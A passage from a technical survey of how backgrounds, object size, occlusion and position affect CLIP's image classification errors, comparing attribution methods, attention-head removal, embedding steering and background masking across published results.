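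The other changes matter less. Turning the picture upside down lowered this model's accuracy to 48.3%, and rotating the picture by up to 45 degrees lowered accuracy to 54.9%. Neither change increased the background-driven share. Mirroring, shifting or cropping the picture changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

### Patch size, resolution and model size

In COVAR, smaller patches and higher resolution help only a little with small objects, which suggests that lost detail is not the main problem. The background-driven columns below give percentages of errors.

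| Model and input width | Training data | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven | Accuracy, object also smaller | Background-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 256 px | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, 224 px | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/32, 224 px | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, 224 px | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
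| ViT-L/14, 224 px | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | OpenAI | 57.6% | 15.3% | 31.8% | 28.4% |
| ViT-L/14, 224 px | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, 224 px | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, 224 px | DFN-5B | 63.2% | 16.2% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| ViT-H/14, 378 px | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues argue that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on background. The DataComp results support this: the background-driven share for small objects is 50.7% with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% with 16-pixel ones. But a picture 256 pixels wide has only 64 of the 32-pixel patches, too few to separate a tiny object from its surroundings, so the attribution method may exaggerate the difference. OpenAI's models differ much less, and before the objects shrink, the model with larger patches has a slightly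 lower share.

Raising the resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels more than doubles the number of patches but improves accuracy on small objects by only 3.5 points. Higher resolution improves ViT-H/14 by 1.1 points. The gains may be small because the generated pictures contain too little detail for a sharper input to recover. Going from ViT-L/14 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 adds 3.4 points. These gains are all small compared with the 25 to 32 points that these models lose when the object shrinks.

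### Small objects and helpful surroundings

COVAR changes the object's size and the amount of scenery together. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, changed only the surroundings. They represented each object in COCO photographs by the average of the patch tokens inside its outline, then searched about 845,000 other objects for the closest match, counting a match as correct if it was the same kind of object. They then painted everything outside the outline grey and repeated the search, still using only the tokens inside the outline.

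EVA-02-CLIP found a correct match 76.7% of the time with the full picture and 37.0% of the time with only the object visible. It kept 81% of its full-picture accuracy for the largest third of the objects, 34% for the middle third and 15% for the smallest third.

Surroundings matter far more for small objects, but here they mostly helped. For each of the ten encoders that Meivar and Avidan tested, greying out the surroundings caused at least four times as many errors as it corrected. The new errors had little to do with scenes. A frisbee on its own matched a cake, and a pair of scissors matched a mobile phone, as one would expect if too few pixels remained to identify the object.

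The grey paint itself caused some of the loss, because the tokens inside the outline absorb information from outside it. When a match failed, the object's description had become more like those of objects on plain backgrounds. The test also uses patch tokens rather than the final embedding used in zero-shot classification.

Earlier, *DetailCLIP* (2022) found a similar decline for whole pictures. CLIP became steadily worse at matching them with text as the largest object in the picture got smaller. CLIP's training may be part of the reason. According to *QLIP* (2025), its encoder learned from pictures of one fixed size and is therefore biased towards medium-scale features.

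### Partly hidden objects

Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, studied hidden objects without a surrounding scene. They generated 300 sequences in which a cartoon ape moves across a plain grey background, behind randomly placed grey triangles that imitate foliage. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose from 24 labels, including "ape", "deer", "helicopter" and "swamp". It failed when the triangles hid more than about 30% of the picture. With about 90% hidden, it was right 2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

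They then aligned the frames so that the ape stayed in the same place, and averaged them, which blurred the triangles and made the ape easier to see. CLIP labelled all the restored pictures correctly at occlusion levels below 90%, and 70% of them at about 90%.

Lost detail is enough to explain these failures, because there was no scenery to mislead CLIP and restoring the ape's shape restored the label. Pflugfelder and colleagues measured how often CLIP missed "ape", but not which labels it chose instead, so we don't know whether any errors were scene labels such as "swamp". If some were, a real swamp in the picture can't have caused them.

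CLIP's accuracy depends on how the hidden parts of an object are spread out, as well as on how much is hidden. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered photographs of 18 kinds of vehicle with grey shapes. A recent CLIP-type model lost 21.6 points of accuracy when broad vertical bars hid about 80% of the picture but left whole strips of the vehicle intact. It lost 60.2 points when thin streaks like rain hid the same amount and broke up every part of the vehicle.

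They also compared older OpenAI models by dividing each model's average accuracy over all levels of occlusion by its accuracy on clear pictures. With small snow-like dots, this ratio was 60.0% for ViT-B/16, 50.2% for ViT-B/32 and 38.2% for a convolutional model. But with broad bars, ViT-B/32 did better than ViT-B/16 (60.6% against 54.5%), so smaller patches are not always an advantage here either.

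In heat maps for ViT-B/16, some of the model's focus moved from the vehicle to the background when streaks covered 20% of the picture, and most of it did when they covered 70%. When a solid block covered part of the picture, the focus stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. The maps show only a few examples, and CLIP couldn't have answered "forest" or "road" because all 18 labels were vehicles. The background may have favoured one vehicle label over another, or there may have been nothing useful left to focus on.

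### Competition from larger objects

When a picture contains several objects, CLIP tends to represent the largest. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with up to five objects and controlled the size of each. They then checked which object's own picture had the embedding closest to that of the scene. In scenes with one large object and three small ones, the large object would be the closest match 25% of the time if size made no difference. It was the closest match 65% of the time with OpenAI's model and 85% with a LAION-trained model. They also compared COCO photographs of four objects with the objects' names, and the largest object's name was the closest match 51% of the time with OpenAI's model.

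Researchers have found that the class token gives more total attention to larger objects. This doesn't necessarily mean that it gives them more attention per patch, because a large object covers more patches and would get more total attention even if every patch counted equally. For the same reason, a lake would get more total attention than a canoe floating on it.

Captions may reinforce the effect. In a sample of 200,000 LAION image-caption pairs, the caption usually mentioned the largest object early, and CLIP's text encoder gives most weight to the object mentioned first. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* also attributes CLIP's focus on prominent objects to the short captions in its training data.

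The wrong labels in these tests match things in the picture, so they are not scene-related labels like the freight car. The two kinds of error can still be hard to tell apart. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* shows that a person beside an aeroplane gets a low score for "person", although the regions that support "plane" include the person. If CLIP outputs "plane", the label fits both the larger object and the airport.

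Some of the information about the smaller object survives. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024), simple classifiers trained to detect objects that the captions left out reached 87% accuracy with the class token and 93% with the average of the object's own patch tokens. More information is lost in crowded scenes. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), classifiers could identify an object's attributes from CLIP's image embedding about 90% of the time with two objects in the scene, but only about 60% with many.

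### Objects away from the centre

CLIP also does worse with objects near the edge of a picture. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 418 photographs of a household object on, under or beside a chair, armchair or table. Objects on the furniture are near the centre, and the others are usually further out. CLIP had four possible answers: the object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) and something else. All 17 models were less accurate on the off-centre objects, by 17.5 to 56.0 points.

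In these photographs, moving the object aside also leaves the chair alone in the middle, so they don't isolate the effect of position. Chew and colleagues so made a second test, called GRID, with one small object on a textured background, either in the centre or at the edge. The object's size stayed the same, and the images contained no furniture.

| Model | Furniture photographs, centre | Furniture photographs, off-centre | GRID, centre | GRID, edge |
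|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 19.1% | 15.7% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 15.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 35.2% | 31.4% |

On GRID the gap is only 2 to 4.5 points. Accuracy was already low, which leaves less room for a drop, but COVAR also suggests that position alone matters little, since shifting the picture by up to 20% lowered the DataComp ViT-L/14's accuracy by just 1.5 points. Most of the gap in the furniture photographs therefore probably comes from competition with other objects in the picture. The 10.5% accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must systematically rank a wrong answer above the right one, and in Chew and colleagues' example that answer is "a chair".

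They trace the problem to the step that combines the patches into one embedding. In one photograph, the class token attended mostly to a table, while other tokens still picked up a bottle near the edge. As a partial fix, they stopped the class token from attending to itself in the last layer and scaled up its attention to all the patches by the same factor, without favouring those at the edge. Accuracy on off-centre objects rose by 17.3 and 14.7 points for the two smaller models listed, but by only 0.6 and 2.9 for the larger ones. The change probably helps because it leaves out the summary the class token brings to the last layer, which is already dominated by the table.

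### Scene pull with size held constant

Measuring the scene's influence separately from the effect of lost detail requires changing how well the scene suits the object without changing the object's size. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) did this in *How Far Is Too Far?*, using 1,137 ImageNet scenes from which they had removed the original object. They pasted in cut-outs of other objects and ranked them by how similar their class was to the original one, according to ten ImageNet classifiers. A scene that had contained a bird might receive another bird or something as different as a television.

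Accuracy fell steadily as the new object became less similar to the original. Across 35 models, it was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar objects than for the most similar, and CLIP showed the same trend. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and scene. Lost detail therefore can't explain the decline, and neither can competition between objects, since each picture had only one main object. The main results average over objects of different sizes, so they don't show whether the decline is steeper for small ones.

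Natural scenes usually made dissimilar objects harder to recognise, but some scenes, more often ones with signs of human activity, made them easier to recognise. The steady decline disappeared when Bersch and colleagues instead ranked the classes by the similarity of CLIP's text embeddings, so the class names alone don't predict which scenes will make recognition harder.

They also looked inside a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. In some errors, many patches identified the object but the final answer was wrong, though the right class was almost always among the top five. But as the scene became less suitable for the object, few patches identified it in most of the additional errors. If CLIP's encoder behaves the same way, which they did not test, scene pull and lost detail are partly linked. A distant canoe covers only a few patches, and an unsuitable background could also make the encoder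 less likely to identify the canoe from them.

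## Tracing a wrong label to image regions and model components

Most experiments on background change the photograph and record the effect on the label. Researchers can also leave the photograph unchanged and trace the score to regions of the image or parts of the network. Tracing gave the lowest estimates of how many of CLIP's errors come from background.

### Blocking one region at a time

Agarwal and colleagues' method, Concept Cluster Importance, first uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the patch tokens into clusters of similar tokens (seven in their illustrations). In a picture of a swan, one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. The method then runs the image encoder once more for each cluster, blocking attention to that cluster's patches in every layer.

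Suppose the picture has cosine similarity $s$ with a label, and $s_k$ when the encoder can't draw on cluster $k$. The cluster's importance is its share of the total fall in similarity:

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Each patch gets the weight of its cluster, which produces a heatmap. Unlike painting regions grey, blocking attention adds no strange shapes or colours to the picture.

To explain an error, Agarwal and colleagues generate a heatmap for the wrong label and measure its overlap with a foreground mask and a background mask. If the foreground drove the error, they use GPT-4o to compare the class names and determine whether it is a look-alike error.

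### Testing the heatmaps

A good heatmap should highlight the pixels that CLIP's prediction depends on. In the deletion test, the researchers replaced pixels with random noise, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and tracked CLIP's accuracy. In the insertion test, they revealed pixels in the same order on a blank canvas. Each test took 100 steps and changed about half the picture. The scores below are the areas under the resulting accuracy curves for ImageNet. The heatmaps were made for the true label.

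| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| Concept Cluster Importance | 0.181 | 0.418 |

The new method outperformed the best competing method by 27% on deletion and 9% on insertion. Its advantage on deletion was larger when matching COCO photographs with captions. On one deletion measure, where lower is better, it scored 0.106 against 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP. The tests add noise to pixels, while the method blocks attention, so the design of the tests doesn't favour the method.

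Pixel-deletion tests mostly check heatmaps for correct labels. When CLIP already mislabels a picture, its accuracy on that picture starts at zero, so deleting pixels can't lower it. The error counts depend on heatmaps for wrong labels, which these tests hardly examine.

### The ImageNet error shares

Agarwal and colleagues classed 9.1% of CLIP's ImageNet errors as background-driven and 46.6% as fine-grained confusion, leaving 44.3% in neither category. They also report 46.6% as the error rate on CounterAnimal's hard photographs, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

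Some of the errors in the 44.3% come from other objects in the picture, such as a bucket or a squirrel, which the masks count as foreground. If such objects counted as background, the share of errors that depend on background could be from 9.1% to 53.4%, even leaving the look-alike errors aside. But labeling a picture "bucket" because it contains a bucket is a different problem from choosing a wrong label because of a grassy field, since the bucket is in the picture.

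The overlap rule is also coarse, and with small objects it can miss background-driven errors as well as overcount them. It uses intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a picture has 196 patches, the object covers 6, and the heatmap highlights 20, of which 5 are on the object. The heatmap's overlap with the object is 5/21, or 0.24, and its overlap with the background is 15/195, or 0.08. If the larger overlap decides, the error counts as foreground-driven even though three quarters of the highlighted area is background.

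### Context inside the object's patches

Self-attention mixes information between patches before the class token collects it, so some information about the lake can reach the image embedding through the canoe's patches. Blocking those patches also blocks that information, but the method attributes the whole fall in similarity to the canoe. Blocking the lake's patches removes the same information, so it counts towards both clusters.

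This could matter a lot, because Meivar and Avidan's test with greyed-out surroundings suggests that an object's patch tokens normally carry a good deal of context.

A more basic problem is that the heatmap shows why the wrong label scored highly, but not why it beat the right one. For the jaguar on the grassland, the animal alone has a similarity of 0.280 with "jaguar" and 0.275 with "cheetah", and the grass adds 0.010 to "cheetah" and nothing to "jaguar". If the contributions add up, the animal supplies 96% of the score for "cheetah", so the method classifies the error as foreground-driven. But "cheetah" leads by only 0.005, so it would lose without the grass, whereas removing the animal would increase its lead. A heatmap of the *difference* between the two scores would therefore attribute the error to the grass.

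Conversely, a lake that adds equally to the scores for "canoe" and "kayak" would look important for either label but would not affect the choice between them.

A single error can also be of both types. One of Agarwal and colleagues' edited pictures shows a barn spider on a beach, and CLIP labels it a crab. The heatmap highlights the beach, but a crab also looks somewhat like a spider, and CLIP might not have chosen a beach animal that looked less like one. The method doesn't record that resemblance. The 9.1% is best read as the share of errors in which the background dominates the wrong label's score, which is a stricter condition than the background changing the answer.

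### Splitting the score among heads and patches

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked inside the encoder instead. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of what all the layers added. Within an attention layer, several attention heads work side by side, each with its own attention weights, and each head's output is a sum over patches. The attention layers' part of the image embedding is therefore

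$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributed from patch $i$. Each piece is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings, so its inner product with "a photo of a lakeshore" gives its contribution to that label's score. Adding up a head's pieces gives the head's contribution, and adding up a patch's pieces gives the patch's contribution.

The researchers first checked which layers matter by replacing a component's output with its average over many images, so that it no longer varied with the image. Doing this to all the MLPs (the non-attention layers) lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. In ViT-L/14, these four layers contain 64 attention heads.

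The TextSpan algorithm describes what each head does using 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description along which the head's output varies most between pictures, removes that direction from the output, and repeats. The model still reached 72.77% accuracy with 60 descriptions per head in place of the full outputs.

Some heads are specialised. One seems to respond to the kind of place, since its top descriptions include "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". Others respond to shapes, colours or the number of objects. Many are less specialised, such as a head whose top descriptions include dogs, toddlers and a waterfront.

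The patch contributions also give a heatmap. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-made outlines, it correctly assigned 75.2% of pixels to object or background, more than any of the six rival methods. Gandelsman and colleagues also subtract one description's heatmap from another's to compare labels, which Concept Cluster Importance does not do. However, their heatmaps have the same problem with mixing, because a patch's contribution may include information that came from elsewhere in the image in earlier layers.

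### Removing the heads that respond to places

If some attention heads encode the background, removing them should improve accuracy on Waterbirds. Gandelsman and colleagues chose the location heads by hand from their descriptions and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result. The last two columns show the average fall in accuracy when a bird is on the wrong background, calculated from their results for four groups of birds.

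| Model | Worst group, unmodified | Random heads removed | Location heads removed | Average drop, unmodified | Average drop, location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 36.6 | 17.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 37.0 | 18.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 29.0 | 14.6 |

The method looks very effective for ViT-L/14 and weak for ViT-H/14 when judged by worst-group accuracy, but the average drop is about half as large in all three models. ViT-H/14's worst group stays low because the model still predicts "waterbird" too rarely (its accuracy on waterbirds on water falls from 69.8% to 62.3%). Removing random heads can raise worst-group accuracy by ten points, which is another reason not to rely on that measure alone.

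This is good causal evidence that a small set of heads carries much of the background's influence on Waterbirds. The remaining half could come from heads without a clear role, or from background information that reached the bird's patches in earlier layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct effects on the embedding, so they can't separate the two.

Peng and colleagues later compared head removal with other methods. On Waterbirds, head removal raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 52.5% to 75.3%, close to the original result. It also narrowed ViT-B/16's gender gap on COCO-GB from 6.2 points to 2.4. But on UrbanCars it lowered ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 63.1% to 53.9%. Accuracy there rose from 37.2% to 50.8% on images with a changed scene, but fell from 82.0% to 58.0% on the usual combinations and from 70.0% to 52.8% on images with a changed companion object.

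All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the gain with changed scenes probably doesn't reflect better recognition of the cars. The model could no longer use the scene, which had been misleading it, and had little other information to use. Peng and colleagues attribute these near-chance results to the disruption to the network. A simpler explanation is that "urban" and "country" describe kinds of places, so removing the location heads removes the information needed to tell them apart.

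Place and object can be hard to separate even in ordinary photographs. In one of Gandelsman and colleagues' examples, a location head matches a picture to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible show the Eiffel Tower. Removing that head could therefore make CLIP worse at naming the tower.

### Finding the harmful heads automatically

Picking heads by hand is slow and subjective. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) automates the selection with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. The method measures how much each head favours one class over the other. Then, using only pictures of birds on the wrong background, it compares those CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. It classes heads that stand out in the errors as spurious and those that stand out in the correct answers as useful. Finally, it replaces the spurious heads' outputs with averages and strengthens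 the useful heads along directions based on GPT-4o's descriptions of how the classes differ.

They tested it alongside head removal with TextSpan. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies, and the CounterAnimal figures are accuracies on the hard photographs.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | TextSpan heads removed | Locate-Then-Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 62.3% | 73.3% |
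| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 61.8% | 74.6% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 71.3% |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-B/16 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-L/14 | 66.1% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| CounterAnimal | ViT-H/14 | 72.7% | 71.4% | 73.8% |

Gains of 21 to 30 points on Waterbirds shrink to about one point or less on CounterAnimal, and removing the TextSpan heads lowers accuracy on the hard photographs. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds, but different heads may matter for snow or tree branches. The small gains also fit the evidence that background explains a smaller share of CLIP's errors on natural photographs than on composites.

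The paper also reports a smaller accuracy gap between the easy and hard photographs with Locate-Then-Correct, but this adds no information beyond the higher accuracy on the hard ones. For each model, the gap and the hard-group accuracy add up to the same total whatever the method, so the gap seems to be calculated from the unmodified model's accuracy on the easy photographs throughout. Showing that a model depends less on background would require comparing its accuracy on both groups after the change.

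On Waterbirds, much of the improvement comes from strengthening the useful heads. Replacing the spurious heads' outputs also helped on its own, but less. The method needs sample images grouped by known bird and background. When it used CLIP's predictions of the groups instead, ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 61.8%, though the two larger models did about as well as before.

Yeo and colleagues then had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird. A different head contributed most, and removing it hurt background recognition much more than removing the spurious heads did. Removing the spurious heads also had little effect when CLIP classified bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". They conclude that these heads represent the association between water and waterbirds rather than the water itself.

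If so, one could weaken the association without stopping CLIP from recognizing the scene, which would avoid the failure on UrbanCars. But it may also be that several heads carry information about the water, and that the others make up for the loss of a few when CLIP names the background. For gender bias, Yeo and colleagues found that the same heads represented both gender and its association with occupations.

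### Smaller components than heads

Since one head can respond to both dogs and waterfronts, some researchers use a finer unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how strongly it is active in this picture, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. In *From What to How*, the dictionary has 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 are active at once. The contribution of direction $j$ to a label's similarity $s$ is roughly

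$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

which estimates how much the similarity would fall if that direction were switched off. This estimate predicted the effect of switching components off better than a common shortcut, which compares a direction with the text embedding and ignores how active the direction is. Many components are still hard to interpret. For ViT-L/14, most of the 17,455 analysed had top-scoring pictures with little visibly in common, although the strongly active ones tended to be clearer.

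To find failures, the researchers recorded how much each component usually contributes to a class's score in that class's own training images. They then looked at images of other things that scored highly for the class and flagged any component that contributed far more than usual. They inspected the flagged components by hand and found more than 220 failure cases.

This procedure is poorly suited to finding ordinary background errors. Grass appears in many pictures of croquet balls, so it contributes to that label in the training pictures. If it contributes the same amount in a picture of an empty field, the contribution doesn't look unusual. The 220 cases therefore show that CLIP fails in several ways, but not how common each kind of failure is.

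The study found that CLIP resists spurious cues better than linear classifiers, but its test favours CLIP. Those classifiers learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, and the test included 50 cues that earlier research had already identified as misleading in ImageNet. CounterAnimal's selection favoured the ImageNet classifiers in a similar way. CLIP is weak with ambiguous names because a word like "crane" in a prompt fits both the bird and the machine, while a classifier trained on pictures of the bird has no reason to connect its "crane" class with machines. More detailed prompts helped most when the picture contained writing, and larger models did better overall.

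A medical example is a stronger test because the researchers changed the cue directly. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images, and found that two components for red or pink colouring in the background counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier with random changes along the red direction, so that redness no longer predicted the answer. After that, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5 points, compared with about 21 before. The encoder had not changed, so the way the classifier used the colour mattered more than the colour's presence in the embedding.

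### Removing a background direction

One can also remove a concept from the final embedding without touching the network. *SwordBench* compares ways of doing this, called steering. Each method takes pictures with and without a concept, such as a water background, and finds a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 that separates them. Steering then subtracts the part of the embedding $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

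$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The simplest way to find $\mathbf{v}$ is to subtract the average embedding of one set of pictures from that of the other. But in the Waterbirds training set, most birds on water are waterbirds, and directions computed from randomly chosen pictures captured the birds instead of the scenery. The researchers had to compare the same type of bird on both backgrounds. In CounterAnimal, the usual background differs by animal, such as snow for polar bears and sky for vultures, so a single direction for "usual background" may not correspond to any specific kind of background.

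*SwordBench* also measures *collateral damage*, the accuracy lost on pictures that never contained the concept. This loss varies widely between methods. One test used photographs of faces and embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Removing attributes such as hats or smiles lowered accuracy at recognising gender by an average of 15.3 points when the direction came from the difference in averages. The loss was 0.02 points when the direction came from a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two sets. On skin lesions, these two methods lost 9.0 and 1.6 points respectively, and one method based on sparse autoencoders lost 0.7. On simpler tests, sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the basic methods.

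A direction that detects a concept well may not work well for removing it. In a test on watermarked pictures with SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, a support vector machine detected the watermark far better than linear artificial tomography did. But removing the support vector machine's direction left 39% of the accuracy loss caused by the watermark, compared with 4% for the other method.

These experiments used classifiers trained on the embeddings, so they don't directly measure zero-shot accuracy. The formula does show what steering would do to CLIP's scores. Up to a scaling that is the same for every class, the score for a name with text embedding $\mathbf{t}_c$ changes by

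$$-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c)$$

In a picture with a lot of water, scores fall most for the labels most closely aligned with the water direction. That would help "canoe" outscore "lakeshore" in a photo of a canoe, but it would lower the score for "lakeshore" just as much in a photo of an actual lakeshore.

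## Cropping or masking the background before classification

One can remove the water from the picture and have CLIP classify what is left, instead of subtracting a water direction from the embedding.

Cropping or masking the background can serve as a remedy for misclassification or as a test of whether the background caused it. A test may use the correct label to find the object, because it is meant to measure what happens when the background is removed, but a remedy has to find the object without knowing what it is. Many disagreements about how well background removal works come from comparing test results with remedy results.

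### Guided cropping

After the canoe example, Saranrittichai and colleagues automated the crop. Their method first has CLIP classify the whole picture and keeps the five highest-scoring names. OWL-ViT, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, then searches for each name separately and returns one box per name. The method keeps the box with the highest detection score, widens it, and has CLIP classify the crop, choosing only among the five names.

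For a square picture of width $w$ and a square box of width $w_b$, the widened box has width

$$w_b + \alpha\,(w - w_b)$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin. A margin of 0 leaves the box as it is, and a margin of 1 gives the whole picture. Saranrittichai and colleagues used 0.2. A 60-pixel box in a 224-pixel picture then becomes 60 + 0.2 × 164 = 92.8 pixels wide, and the original box's share of what CLIP sees rises from 7% to 42%. Margins of 0.1 or less worked less well, perhaps because a very tight crop hides the object's outline.

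Tests of the method used 12,419 ImageNet photographs and a subset of 2,334 in which the object's bounding box covers at most 20% of the picture. The "11 crops" columns use CLIP scores averaged over crops with margins from 0 to 1.

| CLIP model | Small objects, whole picture | One crop | 11 crops | All photographs, whole picture | One crop | 11 crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 52.83% | 55.18% | 56.00% | 63.62% | 63.61% | 64.66% |
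| ViT-B/16 | 57.75% | 58.65% | 59.81% | 68.60% | 68.06% | 68.94% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.78% | 66.02% | 66.92% | 75.15% | 75.00% | 75.71% |

A single crop improves accuracy on small objects but not on the full set. Since the full set includes the small objects, accuracy on the larger ones must have fallen, by about 0.6 points for ViT-B/32. Some of the gain in the "11 crops" columns comes from averaging alone. Without a detector, averaging over random crops that keep at least 90% of the picture's width raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on the full set to 64.42%.

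Guided cropping does not isolate the effect of the background, because it also enlarges the object. CLIP resizes the crop to 224 pixels, so the 60-pixel box becomes 145 pixels wide. With 32-pixel patches, it covers the area of about 20 patches instead of 3.5. An ordinary ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet labels gained 2.5 points from a single crop on the same small objects, slightly more than CLIP's 2.35. Among models with smaller patches, the label-trained ones gained 0.3 points or lost 0.5, while CLIP gained about 1. Much of the improvement for CLIP's ViT-B/32 may therefore come from the extra detail, and perhaps one point from how CLIP in particular uses the surroundings.

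The method also can't correct CLIP when the right name is missing from its top five. If CLIP's five names for a canoe picture are all kinds of shore and dock, the detector never looks for a canoe. For ViT-B/32, the right name came first for 63.62% of all the photographs and was in the top five for 88.15%, so the method couldn't correct about a third of the errors. The detector can't replace CLIP either. When Saranrittichai and colleagues used OWL-ViT as the classifier, it was right only 20.34% of the time. It drew reasonable boxes but confused similar classes, labelling a tiger shark as a snoek, for example.

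### Masking every object and choosing one

Rubinstein and colleagues' method, Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM), does not depend on CLIP's first guess. It is the same method they used to grey out the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. A segmentation model outlines everything in the picture without naming it. OCCAM then crops and enlarges each outlined region and greys out its background, and CLIP classifies each crop separately. Finally, OCCAM selects one crop and uses its label for the whole picture.

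The choice follows either of the two rules from the CounterAnimal test, one based on the correct label and the other on how uncertain a group of CLIP models is. Uncertainty here means the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one name. The method averages this over five CLIP models trained on different data and picks the segment with the lowest average.

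The table shows results for ViT-L/14. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are worst-group accuracies. The last three rows are for AlphaCLIP, which keeps the background.

| Input | Object chosen by | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole picture | – | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% | 87.2% |
| CLIP, grey background | Entropy | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
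| CLIP, grey background | Correct label | 96.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| AlphaCLIP, no outline | – | 79.8% | 90.2% | 23.5% | 87.2% |
| AlphaCLIP, outline | Entropy | 84.7% | 91.2% | 44.7% | 91.2% |
| AlphaCLIP, outline | Correct label | 89.1% | 93.1% | 53.9% | 97.6% |

On ImageNet-9, masking raises CLIP's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.2% when the label is used to choose the segment, and lowers it to 88.6% when it isn't. The outlines and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the 6.6-point difference comes entirely from the choice of segment. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that picking the relevant object is still an unsolved problem, although separating objects is largely solved.

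The two rules lead to surprisingly different results, given that they are almost equally good at telling objects from background. On ImageNet photographs, the label rule ranked a random object segment above a random background segment 90.1% of the time, and the entropy rule did so 89.6% of the time. Both rules can still often pick background when a picture has many segments. With five background segments and independent comparisons, the object would outrank all of them only 59% of the time. The results probably differ because the label rule's mistakes do less damage. When it picks a piece of scenery, it picks one that favours the right answer, whereas the entropy rule can pick one that strongly suggests a wrong answer.

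The label-based results are therefore an upper bound on how much cropping or masking can help. They are more useful for testing whether backgrounds cause the errors, at least on Waterbirds, where accurate outlines of the birds gave almost the same result. Removing the background and enlarging the bird eliminated about three quarters of the errors in that dataset's worst group. This share should be much lower for ordinary photographs, because Waterbirds images are composites made to have misleading backgrounds.

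### The outline as an extra input

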